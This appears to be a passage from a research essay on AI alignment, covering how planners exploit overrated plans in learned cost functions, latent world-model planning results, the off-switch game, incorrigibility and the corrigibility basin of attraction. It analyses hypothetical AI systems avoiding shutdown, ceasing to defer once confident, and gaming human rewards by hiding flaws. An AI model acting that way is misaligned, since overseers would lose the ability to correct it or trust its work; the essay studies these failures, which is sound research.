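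However, the condition covers every plan the planner could choose, while tests usually measure the average error on ordinary plans. A scoring rule could be nearly perfect on a million ordinary plans and wrong by 90 points on one that crushes a child's hand. The average error would be tiny, but a thorough search would probably find that plan.

Searching for the highest-scoring plan also turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and each score contains an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average out to zero over all the plans, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and about 4.9 with a million.

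In this example the overrating does no harm, because the plans are equally good. But if one plan were better than the other 999 by two standard deviations, the planner would choose it only about 12% of the time. The problem is worse when errors are uneven. Suppose 900 of the plans are familiar, with a standard error of 1, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with a standard error of 3. The top familiar plan will be overrated by about 3.2 and the top unfamiliar one by about 7.5, so the planner will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan. This is the statistical basis for Byrnes's warning that a planner tends to find plans that a learned cost function overrates.

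### Does distance to the goal measure progress?

Planners like RoboJEPA's try to minimise a latent distance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this distance ranks plans by real progress, a property the paper calls decision-metric alignment. The main task was PushT, in which a simulated agent pushes a block into position.

Several versions of one world model were trained and tested on how well simple "probes" could read facts such as the block's position from the latent space. Among the versions that trained properly, probe scores differed by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but success at the task ranged from 49% to 93%. Every version contained the relevant information, but they differed in whether being close to the goal in latent space meant being close to it in the simulator.

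Wang and colleagues also ran the planner's candidate plans in the simulator and compared the planner's ranking with the ranking by simulated outcome. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. For the basic model, the correlation was 0.40 for random plans, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the 30 plans with the best scores at the end. The version that succeeded 93% of the time started higher, at 0.54, but also ended near zero. By that stage its remaining plans were presumably all good enough to move the block, so it hardly mattered which one the planner chose, though the choice would matter if one of them also injured somebody.

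Their theory extends the $2e$ bound to allow for an encoder that distorts distances. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest factors by which it stretches a real distance, and $\epsilon$ the largest prediction error. A plan with real cost $c_i$ is certain to rank ahead of one with real cost $c_j$ if

$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\epsilon$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$, a plan that ends 10 centimetres from the goal is certain to beat only plans that end more than 19 centimetres away. As the search narrows to plans of similar quality, fewer pairs meet this condition.

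A planner can mispredict where a plan ends or misjudge how close that end point is to the goal. *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026) measured these errors separately. It started from the same basic model, trained it partly on the model's own predictions, and automatically adjusted a constraint on how the model's encodings are distributed. The table shows how well latent distance matched the physical cost of each plan.

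| Task and end point used | Basic model | CARE-WM |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, actual end point | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| PushT, predicted end point | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Two-Room, actual end point | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Two-Room, predicted end point | 0.85 | 0.93 |

These correlations are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who trained their models for less time and measured physical cost differently. On PushT, most of the improvement came from better prediction. In Two-Room, where a wall separates two rooms, latent distance also became a better measure. Success rose from 84% to 97% on PushT and from 84% to 96% in Two-Room. Once somebody has supplied the goal image, better world modelling can therefore make a system considerably better at pursuing that goal without additional labels.

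*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* left the world model unchanged and improved only the cost used for planning. In one of its tasks, a ball has to go through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. The original cost, a latent distance to the goal, was often too low at a spot just across the wall from the goal, because the two pictures look similar. A small added network learned to adjust this distance by using the order of images in successful attempts, since later images are usually closer to success. Training began with starting positions near the goal and gradually moved them farther away.

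Success rose from 54% to 98% in this task and from 82% to 96% in a maze. When the wall blocked the straight path, the planner succeeded in 22 of 23 cases, up from 4. After the wall and doorway had moved, the adjusted distance ordered 85.8% of pairs of positions correctly, compared with 71.9% for the unadjusted distance.

Nobody had to label which positions were closer to the goal, but the method needs goal images and a signal for when an attempt has succeeded. For a ball in a maze, a program can supply that signal, and researchers can check the scores against physical distance. Neither is possible for human welfare until somebody solves the pointers problem.

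### A system with a reason to defer

Since nobody can guarantee accurate scores for every plan, people need to be able to stop a system that is making a mistake. But as Bostrom argued, most goals give a system a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that has value $U$ for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about $U$. A rational person who knows $U$ will stop the action exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

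$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The right side is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

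If the assistant were certain that the hotel was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking. It would even lose something if Alice might refuse by mistake, so it would do better to make refusal impossible. An assistant therefore has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain and treats Alice's choice as evidence about what is good for her. If it treated her pressing the switch as a random event, waiting would never be its best option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

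Many of the planners in earlier sections lack this uncertainty. RoboJEPA plans as if the goal photograph were exactly right. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that zero-shot methods assume the reward is fully known when the agent starts a task. Developers could add uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much makes a robot less useful, especially when the robot has many actions to choose from.

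The off-switch game is also an argument for something very close to human feedback, because the assistant learns from Alice's judgement of what it proposes to do.

### When the reason disappears

The argument becomes fragile if the person can make mistakes or the assistant can misunderstand them. Suppose the assistant gets the wrong answer from Alice with probability $\varepsilon$. Asking is then worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$, which still beats booking immediately unless $\varepsilon$ is above 31%. Now suppose a more optimistic assistant thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$. As Neth points out, an error rate of only about 1.2% would make this assistant book without asking. Clearer communication would help, but people sometimes mislead others about what they want, or deceive themselves.

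Ignoring a person can be the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. An assistant may also know things that a competent adult doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for.

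| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy, giving the user more information, can make the assistant defer less.

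In that example the user benefits from not being asked, because the assistant shares the user's goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that doesn't. In his example, a programming error gives the system a reward function with the wrong sign 10% of the time. The system then favours a risky action whatever the person's preferences are, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. Half of these cases end in a loss of 50, so the average loss over all cases is 2.5, which is more than the system could ever gain by working properly.

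Wiring the system to obey every shutdown order solves this problem only until the system finds a way to avoid situations in which the order works. Carey concludes that deference based on uncertainty is unreliable when developers have unknowingly made a mistake, which is the case an off switch is meant for.

A better world model can also make deference less likely. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a system that avoids being switched off, learns all it can about people's goals by watching them, and then has no further reason to defer. The hotel assistant could study Alice's past bookings until it was almost certain what she liked. Little would be lost if it was right, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that no amount of observed behaviour can correct a wrong assumption about which of her choices are mistakes. The assistant could become confidently wrong and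 stop listening to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

Developers could build deference in directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi divides a system's objective into five parts: deference, preservation of access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The parts have a strict order of priority, so no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that this works in the version of the game with private information. Developers would still have to define each part correctly, so Carey's concern about programming errors would presumably still apply.

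### How much information selects a goal?

Picking one of $N$ equally likely goals takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the candidates, so picking from a thousand goals takes about 10 questions, and picking from a million takes about 20. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit.

Wrong answers raise the number of answers needed. If people answer correctly 88% of the time, each answer provides about 0.47 bits, and selecting one of a million goals takes at least about 42 answers. If they are right only 62.5% of the time, as the unaided committees were on Shi and colleagues' deliberately difficult tasks, each answer provides less than 0.05 bits and the minimum rises to about 440.

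Actual methods use much more data than the minimum needed to select a goal. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) specifies each task with a formula or with up to 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons judged by the base model itself, enough in principle to select one of $2^{5000}$ goals. Methods use more data partly because nobody chooses comparisons so that each one rules out half of the remaining goals, so many are redundant. A reward model also often has to learn how to recognise a good outcome, as well as which outcomes people want.

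A good world model can learn much of what it needs to recognize a goal before anyone specifies that goal. If a reward is exactly a weighted sum of 100 features that the model already computes, 100 labels on suitable states are enough to calculate the weights. RoboJEPA needs one photograph for a simple task, and the prompt that made a base model behave like an assistant was 671 words long.

A model can also make some goals more probable than others before anyone answers a question. If it gives the right goal a probability of $P$, selecting that goal takes $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. People have to supply only 2 bits if a model of people gives "keep the child safe" a probability of one in four, but about 30 if the probability is one in a billion. If the model's features leave out the child's hand, no number of labels will be enough.

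However good the world model is, prediction alone can't eliminate the need for someone to specify the goal. In the two-room corridor, someone still has to specify whether the robot should reach room A or avoid it, which takes one bit, or choose a rule that determines this.

The amount of information also matters less than whether it covers the right cases. Suppose two goals agree on 10,000 labelled states and differ only when a child's hand is between the gripper and the cup. Those labels can't show which goal is right, but a single label on a picture of the hand in that position could. Somebody has to think of that picture beforehand, or object when they see the robot reach toward a child.

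### Can a roughly right aim correct itself?

People would not need to think of every case if a system with a roughly right goal helped them find its mistakes. Paul Christiano has argued that this is possible for a corrigible system, meaning one that helps people correct it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes his argument that a system with only an approximate model of its overseer's preferences can still predict that the overseer would prefer a more accurate one, so it would help to improve itself and build better successors. The starting points from which this works are called a basin of attraction because they all lead to the same place.

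A corrigible system differs from one given fixed values that are slightly wrong. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano, who expects a system with slightly wrong values to prefer successors that share them, so the error would persist. A good world model should help a corrigible system, because predicting that people object to being deceived or to having the off switch disabled is much easier than predicting everything they value.

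Suppose a system starts with 100 faults, and each revision removes half of them and adds 2 new ones. The number falls to 52, then 28, then 16, and eventually settles at about 4. Starting with 300 faults would lead to the same number, so the developers wouldn't have to be very accurate at first. But if 20 of the original faults never appear in testing, all 20 will remain.

The argument in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* assumes that the system is willing to change its goal, even though its current goal will always give it a reason not to. It also assumes that the system cares about what people want, and that its revisions bring it closer to their values overall without first taking it out of the basin. The essay suggests that a capable AI might be persuaded of much of this, partly because the purpose of anything people build is whatever its makers intended. But Bensinger's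 genie could accept every step of that reasoning without being motivated by it. The essay says that an AI with no interest in what people want is outside the basin, so a good world model is not enough to put a system inside it.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the revisions would probably not reach the most important faults. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix the leaks they find on the lake, and further tests there will then reveal little. For an AI, the storm is the situation after it has carried out large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Like Byrnes, the essay warns that training against visible faults may only hide them.

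The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, but that conclusion depends heavily on guesses about how many hidden faults a future system would have. Shipbuilders succeed because they can calculate the force of waves they have never tested a ship against. A good world model might similarly help developers anticipate unfamiliar situations. But it would also have to predict how the system's goals will change as it learns, and the essay argues that the AI would have to guess at this, as its developers would.

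The corrections come from people, who sometimes reward work that only looks good. A reward model fitted to their judgements is another imperfect score, so choosing the plans it scores highest also tends to favour plans it overrates. If a robot's owner rewards it for a tidy-looking room, it may learn to push the mess under the bed, and further praise will strengthen the habit.
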